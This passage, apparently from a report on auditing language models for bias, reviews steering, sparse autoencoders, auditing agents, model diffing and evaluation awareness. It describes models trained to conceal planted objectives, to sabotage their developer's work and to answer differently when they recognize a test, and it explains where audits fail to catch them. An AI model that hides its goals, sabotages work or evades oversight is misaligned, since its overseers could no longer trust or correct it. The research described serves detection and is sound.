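An auditor can also build a vector for the quality that a decision is supposed to reward. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built one for expertise by subtracting the average activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for sentences by self-described experts.

Without steering, Gemma 2 2B would hire 49.6% of the candidates in the 111 IT résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study. Using the vector to steer the model towards expertise raised this to 74.6%, and steering away from it lowered it to 24.8%. The vector therefore affects hiring decisions, and a candidate's identity could bias them if it changes the activations in the same direction.

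Fuentes and Mueller took 2,000 questions about 20 occupations and added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They measured how far the model's activations pointed in the direction that represents the user's expertise. In Gemma 2 2B, white and Black users had higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users. The pattern was different in the larger Gemma 2 9B, where Black, Hispanic and low-income users had high scores. Stating the user's occupation generally reduced these differences.

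Race and gender had little effect on the reading level of the models' answers, but income did affect it. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of outputs can miss biases inside a model. But reading level is a crude measure of how a model treats someone, and a better test of the answers might have found a difference. For a hiring model, the auditor could compare expertise scores for the same résumé under a woman's and a man's name, then use a paired test to see whether any difference affects the decision.

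### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require the auditor to name a concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the activations into many parts that the auditor can inspect. It is a second neural network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and learns to reconstruct the activations from that list. Each position in the list is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) explains that large models tend to represent many factors in overlapping directions, and that the longer list can help separate them.

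In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used this method on two Gemma 2 models. They ran hospital discharge notes through the models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

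To test whether this feature affected the models' answers, the researchers increased its activation and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

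Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46%. The method was much less effective on realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from their notes. Setting all the race-related features they had found to zero changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by less than 3%. Simply telling the models to ignore race reduced the racial gap in four of five tests. The researchers suggest that in complex cases, race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical information.

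Removing features can also make a bias worse. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma 2 9B to match occupations with racial groups, genders and levels of education. They measured how far its answers for race and gender departed from an even split. Removing the features that most influenced how the model matched names to groups reduced the racial skew by 34.2% and the gender skew by 6.1%, and the model could still recognize the race and gender of names almost as well. But when they removed features chosen the same way for education, the model assigned too many occupations a bachelor's degree, and its departure from US employment statistics grew by 75.5%. Removing features chosen by another method increased the racial skew by more than 95%.

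The result also depends on the autoencoder. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared three sets of autoencoders and found that removing stereotype features greatly reduced bias with one set but had almost no effect with the other two. No feature worked for every category of bias. In models that process images and text, *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) found that stronger edits reduced gender disparities but also lowered general performance.

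An autoencoder can also miss an attribute that the model encodes. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers of their mortgage model and found no feature that stood for race. Yet the average activations for Black and white names differed, and steering with that difference could reverse decisions. They suggest that the information was spread over many features or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. Failing to find a race feature is therefore not evidence that a model ignores race.

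## Can auditors find a bias that nobody thought to test for?

Most of the methods so far require the auditor to name an attribute, such as race or sex, before testing for it. Suppose a shop buys a chat assistant that the supplier has secretly trained to recommend Fanta whenever customers ask about drinks. The assistant behaves normally on every other subject, and the shop's auditor doesn't know that the bias exists.

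Standard bias tests compare groups such as women and men, so an assistant that favours a soft drink would pass them. Adding a test for soft drinks would catch only that kind of bias, and the next supplier might favour an airline or a political party. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search proposes its own attributes to test, but it starts from a known decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Inspecting the training data may not help either, because subliminal learning can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it.

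Random questions would rarely be about soft drinks, and a single answer recommending Fanta wouldn't look suspicious. To notice the bias, the auditor has to ask about soft drinks several times and see that the answer hardly changes.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI system that independently questions another model and reports suspicious behaviour. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher gives Petri a list of short instructions, called seeds, each describing something to investigate. For each seed, an auditor model plans and holds a conversation with the model under test. It can play the user, invent tools and their outputs, write the first words of that model's answer, or return to an earlier point and try a different question. A judge model then scores each transcript on traits such as deception and flattery, and researchers read the transcripts with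 the most worrying scores.

Petri came with 111 seeds, which cover dangers such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down. These seeds test for known problems, so an assistant that favours Fanta could score well on all of them. Researchers can write their own seeds, but they must first decide what kind of behaviour to look for. Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute also uses it. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops it.

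In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a more open-ended agent, which they call an investigator. It is instructed to find a hidden behaviour in the target model, with no hint of the subject. The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it chats with the target and uses any other tools the researchers provide. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it must submit ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them describes the real behaviour. This scoring is generous, because someone auditing a real model would still have to find out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

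### The hidden-objective exercise

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether people could find an objective planted in a language model. They trained the model to exploit 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

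Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed despite extensive efforts. This comparison covers only one model and four teams, and it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered, because the successful teams had both.

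Unlike people, software can repeat the exercise without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and read its activations solved the exercise in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the data and reading the activations were both key to success. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

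In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a public copy of the exercise by training Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way. They had the model write the user's next message and, separately, continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. These two black-box methods had revealed something about the supposed flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they revealed almost nothing in the copy. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that became active when the model added needless decimal points, recommended films or showed several other planted habits. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

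### Fifty-six models

AuditBench tests agents on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, some of which are biases, such as a preference for Russia's interests or scepticism towards AI regulation. They planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, and trained the model not to confess with either a weaker or a stronger method. These four combinations produced 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

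| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three ways of prompting outside ordinary chat, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
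| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results. The same prompting methods didn't help when the auditing agent had to run them itself, partly because it often didn't use them. For example, it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

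One biased model gave only positive feedback to users from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this bias in ordinary chat. When the helper had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained with documents and 14 of 16 on one trained with conversations. An auditor asking ordinary questions about political or commercial favouritism might never have posed as an Anthropic employee.

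White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

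In the 2025 exercise, only the teams with inside access succeeded. Those teams also had training data, which the AuditBench investigator lacked, and this may partly explain why the results seem to conflict. The investigator's white-box tools also produced long, noisy output that it often misread. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence.

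### Comparing a model with its base

The white-box tools in AuditBench examined a single model. An auditor who also has the base model, the version before further training, can look for what changed. This narrows the search without requiring a list of subjects to test.

The simplest way to compare two models is to look only at their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users to two models, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the differences that recurred. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found changes that Google hadn't documented, such as an increase in the share of answers using tables from 0.7% to 13.9% in the newer version.

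The comparison missed a more important kind of change. Another model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, but its answers to these prompts never stated the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that the model wrote shorter, less detailed answers, a side effect of the training, but they did not find the assumption. A second method, which passed the same answers through a sparse autoencoder, missed it too.

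A model's scores for possible next words contain more information than the words it writes. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the base model's scores from those of the changed model at 30 positions in each of about 1,000 unrelated texts. It lists the 100 words whose scores rose most at each position, then finds the words that appear most often across the lists.

They tried this on the public copy of the exercise model. Many of the top words were forms of "AI", which fits an objective about AI reward models. Others included "chocolate", "aluminum" and "Kotlin", a programming language. In total, the method produced words related to about a third of the 52 planted biases. Spanish or multilingual texts also produced colour words, which matched a bias affecting only answers in Spanish.

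Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases when they matched the words to them. An auditor who saw only the word "Tech" would be unlikely to guess that the model tended to urge people to follow technological progress. The words suggest subjects to test but don't identify the biases. They are still useful because a few dozen subjects are few enough for an auditor to test each one with repeated questions or paired prompts.

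### Amplifying the difference

In *Distill to Detect*, researchers from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Cisco amplified the difference between two models until it showed in conversation. They planted a preference for owls or for Fanta in a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B. The altered models often named the favourite when asked about animals or soft drinks but almost never mentioned it otherwise.

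The method has four steps:

1. Run the suspected model on 5,000 ordinary requests, unrelated to the bias, and record the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
2. Take the base model, fix its weights, and attach a small block of adjustable numbers. The base model processes the block as if it were 16 extra tokens before every prompt.
3. Adjust the block until the base model's probabilities are as close as possible to the suspected model's.
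4. Question the base model, with the block attached, using an auditing agent.

A preference for owls slightly changes the suspected model's word probabilities, even on unrelated requests. It pushes the same few words in the same direction across many requests, whereas the other effects of training vary from one request to the next. The block is too small to copy every change, so it mostly learns the ones that recur. On ordinary requests, some of the other effects push the probability of "owl" back down, which helps to hide the preference. The block copies the upward push but leaves out much of what was hiding it.

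Let b be the average amount by which the suspected model raises the scores of owl-related words on ordinary requests. Let r be the part of b that comes from changes the block leaves out. The block then raises these scores by b − r, so it multiplies the bias by

(b − r)/b = 1 − r/b.

Suppose the preference raises the scores by 1.0 and the other changes lower them by 0.8, so b is 0.2. If the block leaves out three-quarters of the other changes, r is −0.6 and the ratio is 1 + 0.6/0.2 = 4. A block large enough to copy everything would make r zero and the ratio 1, which means no amplification. A block that is too small would also leave out part of the preference. Of the five sizes the researchers tried, from 4 to 64 tokens, 16 worked best.

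The researchers checked the theory by breaking the difference between the models into components. The eight strongest contained 86% of the push towards owl-related words but only 51% of the total difference, which confirms that the preference is concentrated in a few components. But a ratio of 0.86 is below 1, so this calculation doesn't show the amplification that the theory allows. The evidence for amplification comes from questioning the models.

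### How often the agents found the preference

The researchers ran each auditing agent in 30 separate sessions per model. A session counted as a success only if the agent named the planted preference.

| Model and preference | Agent | Suspected model | After amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | AuditBench investigator | 13% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
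| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | AuditBench investigator | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | Petri | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | Petri | 8% | 47% |

Petri's improvement on owls is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.6), but the investigator's could be (z = 1.6). All sessions in a given condition used the same trained model, so the table doesn't show how much results would vary if an auditor repeated the training.

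The preference also survived further training. The researchers trained an owl model on math problems, which raised its score on a math test from 68.5% to 78.5%. After amplification, Petri found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions (93%), compared with 100% before the math training. The rate in the main experiment was 70%, so detection can vary considerably even for the same preference.

### What the amplification depends on

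An auditor needs the base model and the suspected model's output probabilities. A company that hires a supplier to adapt an open model may have both, but a customer who can only send messages to a commercial model usually has neither.

The way the researchers planted the preferences may have made them easier to amplify. They used subliminal learning from a copy of the base model that was instructed to name owls or Fanta as its favourite. The small block occupies the same place in the model as an instruction would, so it is well suited to reproducing an instruction's effect. For comparison, the researchers tried nine sizes of LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights. The Fanta preference reached 74%, but Petri never found it in more than 47% of sessions. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the match between the block and the original instruction, rather than to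 size alone.

The wording of the instruction mattered less. The method also worked when the instruction described an owl without naming it, even when the description was 272 tokens long. But these were still instructions, and the researchers warn that amplification may be weaker if someone plants a bias through poisoned data or by editing weights directly, because the changes may be less concentrated. They leave demographic stereotypes and political framing for future work.

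The agents also had more help than the shop's auditor would. The researchers replaced Petri's default seeds with five in which they told the agent that the model had a hidden preference and instructed it to ask many short questions about favourites. One seed listed animals, drinks and brands among the subjects to cover. The agent therefore had the kind of bias and a rough method for revealing it, but not the specific preference. The same strategy could easily miss a model that judged one company's safety record too kindly but named no favourite company when asked.

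### False alarms

In open-ended audits of the owl and Fanta models, auditors reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted, in about a quarter of sessions. In about 60% of those sessions, it was their only conclusion. If sessions were independent, an auditor who ran ten and accepted any bias reported in at least one would accept this finding 94% of the time.

The researchers therefore measure how many sessions report the same preference, but agreement alone doesn't separate true findings from false ones. A false preference for nuclear energy reported in a quarter of sessions would appear in seven or eight out of 30, whereas the AuditBench investigator found the planted preference for owls in only four before amplification. An auditor who trusted the more frequent finding would have chosen nuclear energy. Amplification helps because a preference that appears in nearly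 every session is easier to distinguish from these false findings, but on Qwen3 the planted preferences still appeared in fewer than half of the sessions.

The finding about nuclear energy may be correct. The owl and Fanta models came from the same base model, which may already favour nuclear power, or the agents' questions may have encouraged such answers. An auditor could ask the base model the same questions, then give it pairs of energy proposals that differ only in whether the plant is nuclear or another type. A consistent difference would confirm that the type of plant affects its answers, but the auditor would still need to check whether this was a bias or a reasonable judgement about cost or safety.

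The paper reports no audits of an unbiased model, so it gives no overall false alarm rate. Further training always changes a model, even when the training is harmless. The small block will still learn the differences that recur most, and an agent told to find a hidden preference may describe one of them as a bias. AuditBench has a similar limitation, since each of its 56 models had a planted behaviour.

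*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing process on five models: three versions of Claude trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it, and two harmless controls. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read high-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours, though the controls also showed some suspicious behaviour.

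Petri's individual scores usually flagged the sabotage correctly, but averaging hid the evidence. If 5 of 2,000 conversations score 10 and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.02. An audit that reports only averages can miss a bias that appears on one subject for the same reason, but reporting every suspicious session will produce many false alarms. Reading the unusual transcripts and testing each suspicion on new prompts is safer.

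### Biases nobody planted

There is some evidence that auditors can find unplanned biases without first choosing a subject to test. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the activations of two models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one list of features for both models. They reserved some places in the list for features that only one model could use.

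Researchers found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is uniquely superior. Changing the Qwen feature turned censorship and pro-government answers on or off, and strengthening the Llama feature produced claims of American superiority. As with other steering experiments, an auditor would still need paired questions, in this case about different countries, to measure the bias in ordinary conversations.

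The method can also produce false alarms. In artificial data with known differences, reserving positions for each model helped the researchers find more of the real differences, but it generally produced more false ones too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a problem is worse than investigating a harmless difference. That is reasonable if people have time to check the results.

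A comparison also can't reveal a bias that both models share. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the open models they tested generally judged Western countries more favourably than countries in the Global South. A comparison of two models with this tendency might show no difference. Comparing a model with its base has the same weakness, because the base may have learned the bias from its original training text.

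Amplification may also work less well on large commercial models. The planted models had received little further training, mainly to instil one preference, whereas a company changes many habits at once when it turns a base model into an assistant. The most consistent differences would probably be in politeness, formatting and refusals. A small block might learn those and miss a bias that affects one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops more diffusely.

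A developer could reduce this problem by comparing versions of the model from just before and just after each stage of training, because fewer behaviors change in a single stage. It could then choose subjects for paired tests based on the words or features that changed most. Outsiders could do the same only if the developer gave them access to those versions.

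## Does an audit describe the system that people go on using?

An audit tests one system, with one set of inputs, on one date. An employer who relies on the result assumes that it still applies to the software screening next month's applicants. That assumption can be wrong if the supplier changes the model, if the model behaves differently inside a larger system or when it detects a test, or if the company shows the auditor something other than what its customers use.

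### When the model changes

Many employers use language models run by a provider such as OpenAI. Their software sends each job application to the provider along with a model's name, and the provider can change the model behind that name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same bias test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

The models acted as venture investors. Each read a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each pitch, the profiles differed only in the founder's university and the founder's name, which suggested a sex and one of six origins. The universities were three elite ones (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three non-elite ones (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). The models' preference for elite graduates is large enough to track over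 time, though Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair.

Only one of the four models in the first test, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts. The table shows Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Effect on GPT-4.1's investment | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
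|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966. An auditor who treated all 5,400 answers in each run as independent would find that four of these five effects had changed significantly. But the answers came from only 36 names. When Facchini allowed for this, the study's nine effects, taken together, still differed between the two years (p = 0.005). No single change was significant after correction for multiple tests, so it is less certain which effects changed.

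The cause is also unclear. OpenAI says its infrastructure changes a few times a year and this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but no document links such a change to these results. Facchini's software didn't record which model answered in 2025.

Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the difference. In the five weeks between the last two tests, the elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the second change was not significant once Facchini allowed for the number of names. Both changes are larger than GPT-4.1's over a year. If bias can vary this much between runs, a single audit measures it imprecisely even on the day of the audit.

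### Successors and notice periods

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to a newer one. Facchini compared four models with their successors.

| Older and newer model | Elite effect (d), older | Elite effect (d), newer | Gap in average investment, older | Gap in average investment, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.34 | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
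| DeepSeek V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Every model favoured elite graduates. Taken together, the nine effects changed between the older and newer models in all four pairs, but the elite effect alone changed significantly only for DeepSeek after the strictest correction. Mistral's effect size (d) for elite graduates more than doubled even though its gap in euros fell slightly, because the newer model's investments varied much less.

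DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received to whether they received any. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at these amounts would report an improvement.

The direction of the bias changed less between models than its size did. Facchini tested six models on six pitches and found a significant advantage for elite graduates in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. An employer can therefore use an old audit to decide which bias to look for in a new model, but not to predict how large it will be.

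Employers may get little warning of a change. For retiring a standard model, Google states no minimum notice, Anthropic states 60 days, and OpenAI and Mistral state six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its changelog.

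An organization that runs an open model on its own computers avoids these surprises, but it can still change the model, such as by compressing it to save memory. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proposes a standard set of tests for comparing a model's biases before and after compression.

### When the model is part of a team

Auditors often test one model at a time, but some systems have several models discuss a case before deciding. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examined how such groups handle a bias their members share.

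The researchers took 120 real emergency cases and made versions of each that differed only in the word giving the patient's race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first chose a level of urgency independently, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers tried five models with four patterns of discussion, which gave 20 teams, and ran each team three times. Depending on the pattern, each copy read the answers of all the others, of two neighbours, or of only the previous copy, or read answers passed through a central member.

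In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams on average gave the Black version of a patient more urgent care than the white version. The other three runs showed no gap. All 60 runs used the same cases and only five models, so they aren't 60 independent confirmations.

The average gaps were small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level. A gap of 0.05 would arise if the version with a Black patient was rated one level more urgent in 1 case out of 20 and both versions got the same rating in the rest. A shift towards more urgent care can still harm other patients, because a hospital that sees one patient sooner makes someone else wait.

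One case shows why discussion didn't remove the bias. Three of the five copies initially rated the Black version one level more urgent than the white version, and the other two rated both versions the same. After one round of discussion, those two joined the majority, which made the team's answer unanimous, and nothing in the record of either version looked wrong.

Several common checks missed the problem:

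- The models were about equally accurate for Black and white versions, so comparing error rates suggested that they were fair.
- In a further test with written reasons, the decision differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.
- Telling the final step to be fair, or removing words about race from what it read, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02. By then, the members' urgency ratings already carried the bias.

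A paired test of each model by itself would have revealed the racial bias. Changing the race altered between 6% and 11% of the models' independent ratings, usually in the same direction as in the teams. But the test wouldn't have predicted the size of the team's bias. When each copy read only the previous copy's answer, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.064 for Qwen3 and shrank from 0.086 to 0.053 for Mistral. An auditor has to run the complete system on both versions of a case and compare the final decisions.

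The results for sex were different. Tests of single models found no bias, but when models communicated through a central member, requests for medical imaging shifted in favour of men in all ten cases where the gap changed. This is weak evidence of harm, since it rests on ten cases and the shift had disappeared by the final decision. It would matter if doctors acted on the discussion instead.

To reduce the bias, Wang and colleagues gave the five copies different demographic versions of the same patient. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the gap between copies that saw a Black patient and those that saw a white one shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, where each copy read only the previous one's answer, the gap grew for three of the five models. Removing the race label before the first step was simpler and eliminated the gap without reducing accuracy. That works when the label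 is the only clue to race, but real medical notes can also contain proxies for race.

Bias can also depend on the software around the model. An agent may ask for more information about some applicants than others, which a test of a single answer can't detect, so *AgentFairBench* (2026) measures these requests as well as the decisions. The answers a test allows can also hide a bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes conflicting audits of Jev, a model designed to make decisions. One audit found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, partly because the model could answer "don't know". Another found that without this option, the model made confident, stereotyped choices where it had previously abstained. An employer whose software accepts only yes or no therefore can't rely on a test that also allowed "don't know".

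### When the model recognizes the test

Paired tests look artificial, so a model that receives the same application under four names may recognize a bias test and answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use in their activations. As with race, the fact that a model encodes this distinction doesn't prove that the distinction affects its decisions.

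*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared obvious tests with disguised ones. Fourteen models divided $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. In the obvious tests, the requests were identical except for the names, and the typical model divided the money equally every time. In the disguised tests, the requests also described different circumstances, which Lukk balanced across groups so that they would cancel out on average. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between women and men from $25 to $102.

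Recognition is one possible explanation, but Lukk gives two others. The models may have learned from similar bias tests in their training data, or they may be right to treat identical requests equally. Random variation could also account for part of the increase, because the averages use the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Chance differences therefore raise the averages, except when a model divides the money equally and there is no gap.

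Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether models recognize these tests. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five recent models. In separate sessions, they showed each model an earlier request and asked what it was for. When the applications differed only in names that suggested race, the models identified the purpose as bias testing every time when choosing from a list of options, and 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

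How often the models identified disguised requests as bias tests depended on how the researchers asked. When the models chose from a list, they picked bias testing for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests that didn't compare demographic groups. When they answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised requests as bias tests, so the list had probably suggested the answer.

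Models also ranked all applicants equally in every obvious test, whether the applications differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The equal rankings therefore don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. Recognition and equal rankings always occurred together, so Vohra and Ravikiran couldn't test whether one caused the other.

Even with the test disguised, no demographic effect remained significant after correction. The hiring results ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest penalty Lukk had reported for any group, but the lending and emergency care results did not. Being first on the list improved an applicant's rank by about as much as the largest demographic effect measured.

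Other researchers have changed how much a prompt resembles a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models for pronouns to describe people with features such as long hair or a moustache. In most of the models, adding instructions or references to gender moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another, generally from "he" towards "they". But asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" changes the question as well as how much the prompt resembles a test. Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models knew they were being tested.

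In the clearest experiment, Betley and colleagues added a sentence to their donation-bet prompts saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. This greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models they tried, nearly eliminating it in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversing it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the sentence may have acted as a warning to be careful, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model recognizes a test by itself. The bias also favoured good causes rather than a demographic group.

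None of these studies shows that a model's measured bias against women or a racial group changes when the model recognizes a test. That remains a reasonable concern, and researchers could investigate it by weakening the internal signal that distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use, then repeating a paired test on the same applications. Until then, auditors can reduce the risk by mixing test applications with ordinary ones and varying details other than the name.

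### When the auditor sees something else

A company could also give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence. The auditor privately collects cases with known correct answers, then checks the company's answers for accuracy as well as for a gap between groups, because altering answers to hide a gap usually makes some of them wrong.

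Suppose the auditor has 100 men and 100 women, of whom 50 men and 30 women are qualified. The company's real model forwards 50 men and 30 women and makes 20 mistakes, including 7 qualified women it rejected. In the answers the auditor receives, 50 women are forwarded instead of 30. If the extra 20 are a random selection from the 70 rejected women, about 2 will be qualified and 18 won't. This corrects 2 mistakes and adds 18, for a total of 36 mistakes, or 18% of the applications. If good models for this task are wrong about 10% of the time, the auditor has reason to be suspicious.

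The guarantee comes from geometry. Each set of answers to n cases is a point in a space with n dimensions. The auditor accepts any set within a distance τ of the correct answers as accurate enough to be real. These sets form a ball. The sets with equal selection rates lie on a flat surface at a distance δ from the ball's centre, and the surface cuts through the ball in a smaller ball of radius

√(τ² − δ²).

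The researchers assume that a dishonest company gives the auditor the gap-free answers closest to its real ones. The auditor detects the deception if those answers fall outside the smaller ball.

When δ is close to τ, the smaller ball is tiny and the auditor will almost always detect the deception. The auditor will never detect it when δ is zero, because the correct answers have no gap, so accurate answers can also have no gap. If every plausible model is equally likely, the auditor can calculate the chance of detection before starting.

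The defence works best when the groups differ in qualifications, which is also when a gap in selection rates is hardest to interpret. If women and men are equally qualified, a biased company could escape detection.

The auditor must also keep the data private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always pass both checks if it knows which answers the auditor will accept. The method avoids false alarms only if every honest model meets the auditor's standard of accuracy. The auditor could wrongly accuse a company whose model is honest but inaccurate if the standard is based on the best available models.

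In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points could be hidden from an auditor who did not check accuracy. When the researchers set a standard of accuracy and increased the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that could be hidden shrank to zero for only one of four combinations of task and model, which involved recognizing whether someone was smiling. The correct answer is usually obvious in that task, so altered answers stand out. Hiring decisions are much less clear-cut, so the accuracy standard would probably be a weaker defence there.

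These results assume that the company can identify every test case and see them all before answering. An auditor who submits cases gradually through an ordinary customer account would be harder to deceive.

### Monitoring a system in use

*Aequitas* (2018), which introduced a toolkit for bias audits, recommended repeating audits periodically after a model goes into use. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) advises employers to repeat them after each model update and to use data from real applicants.

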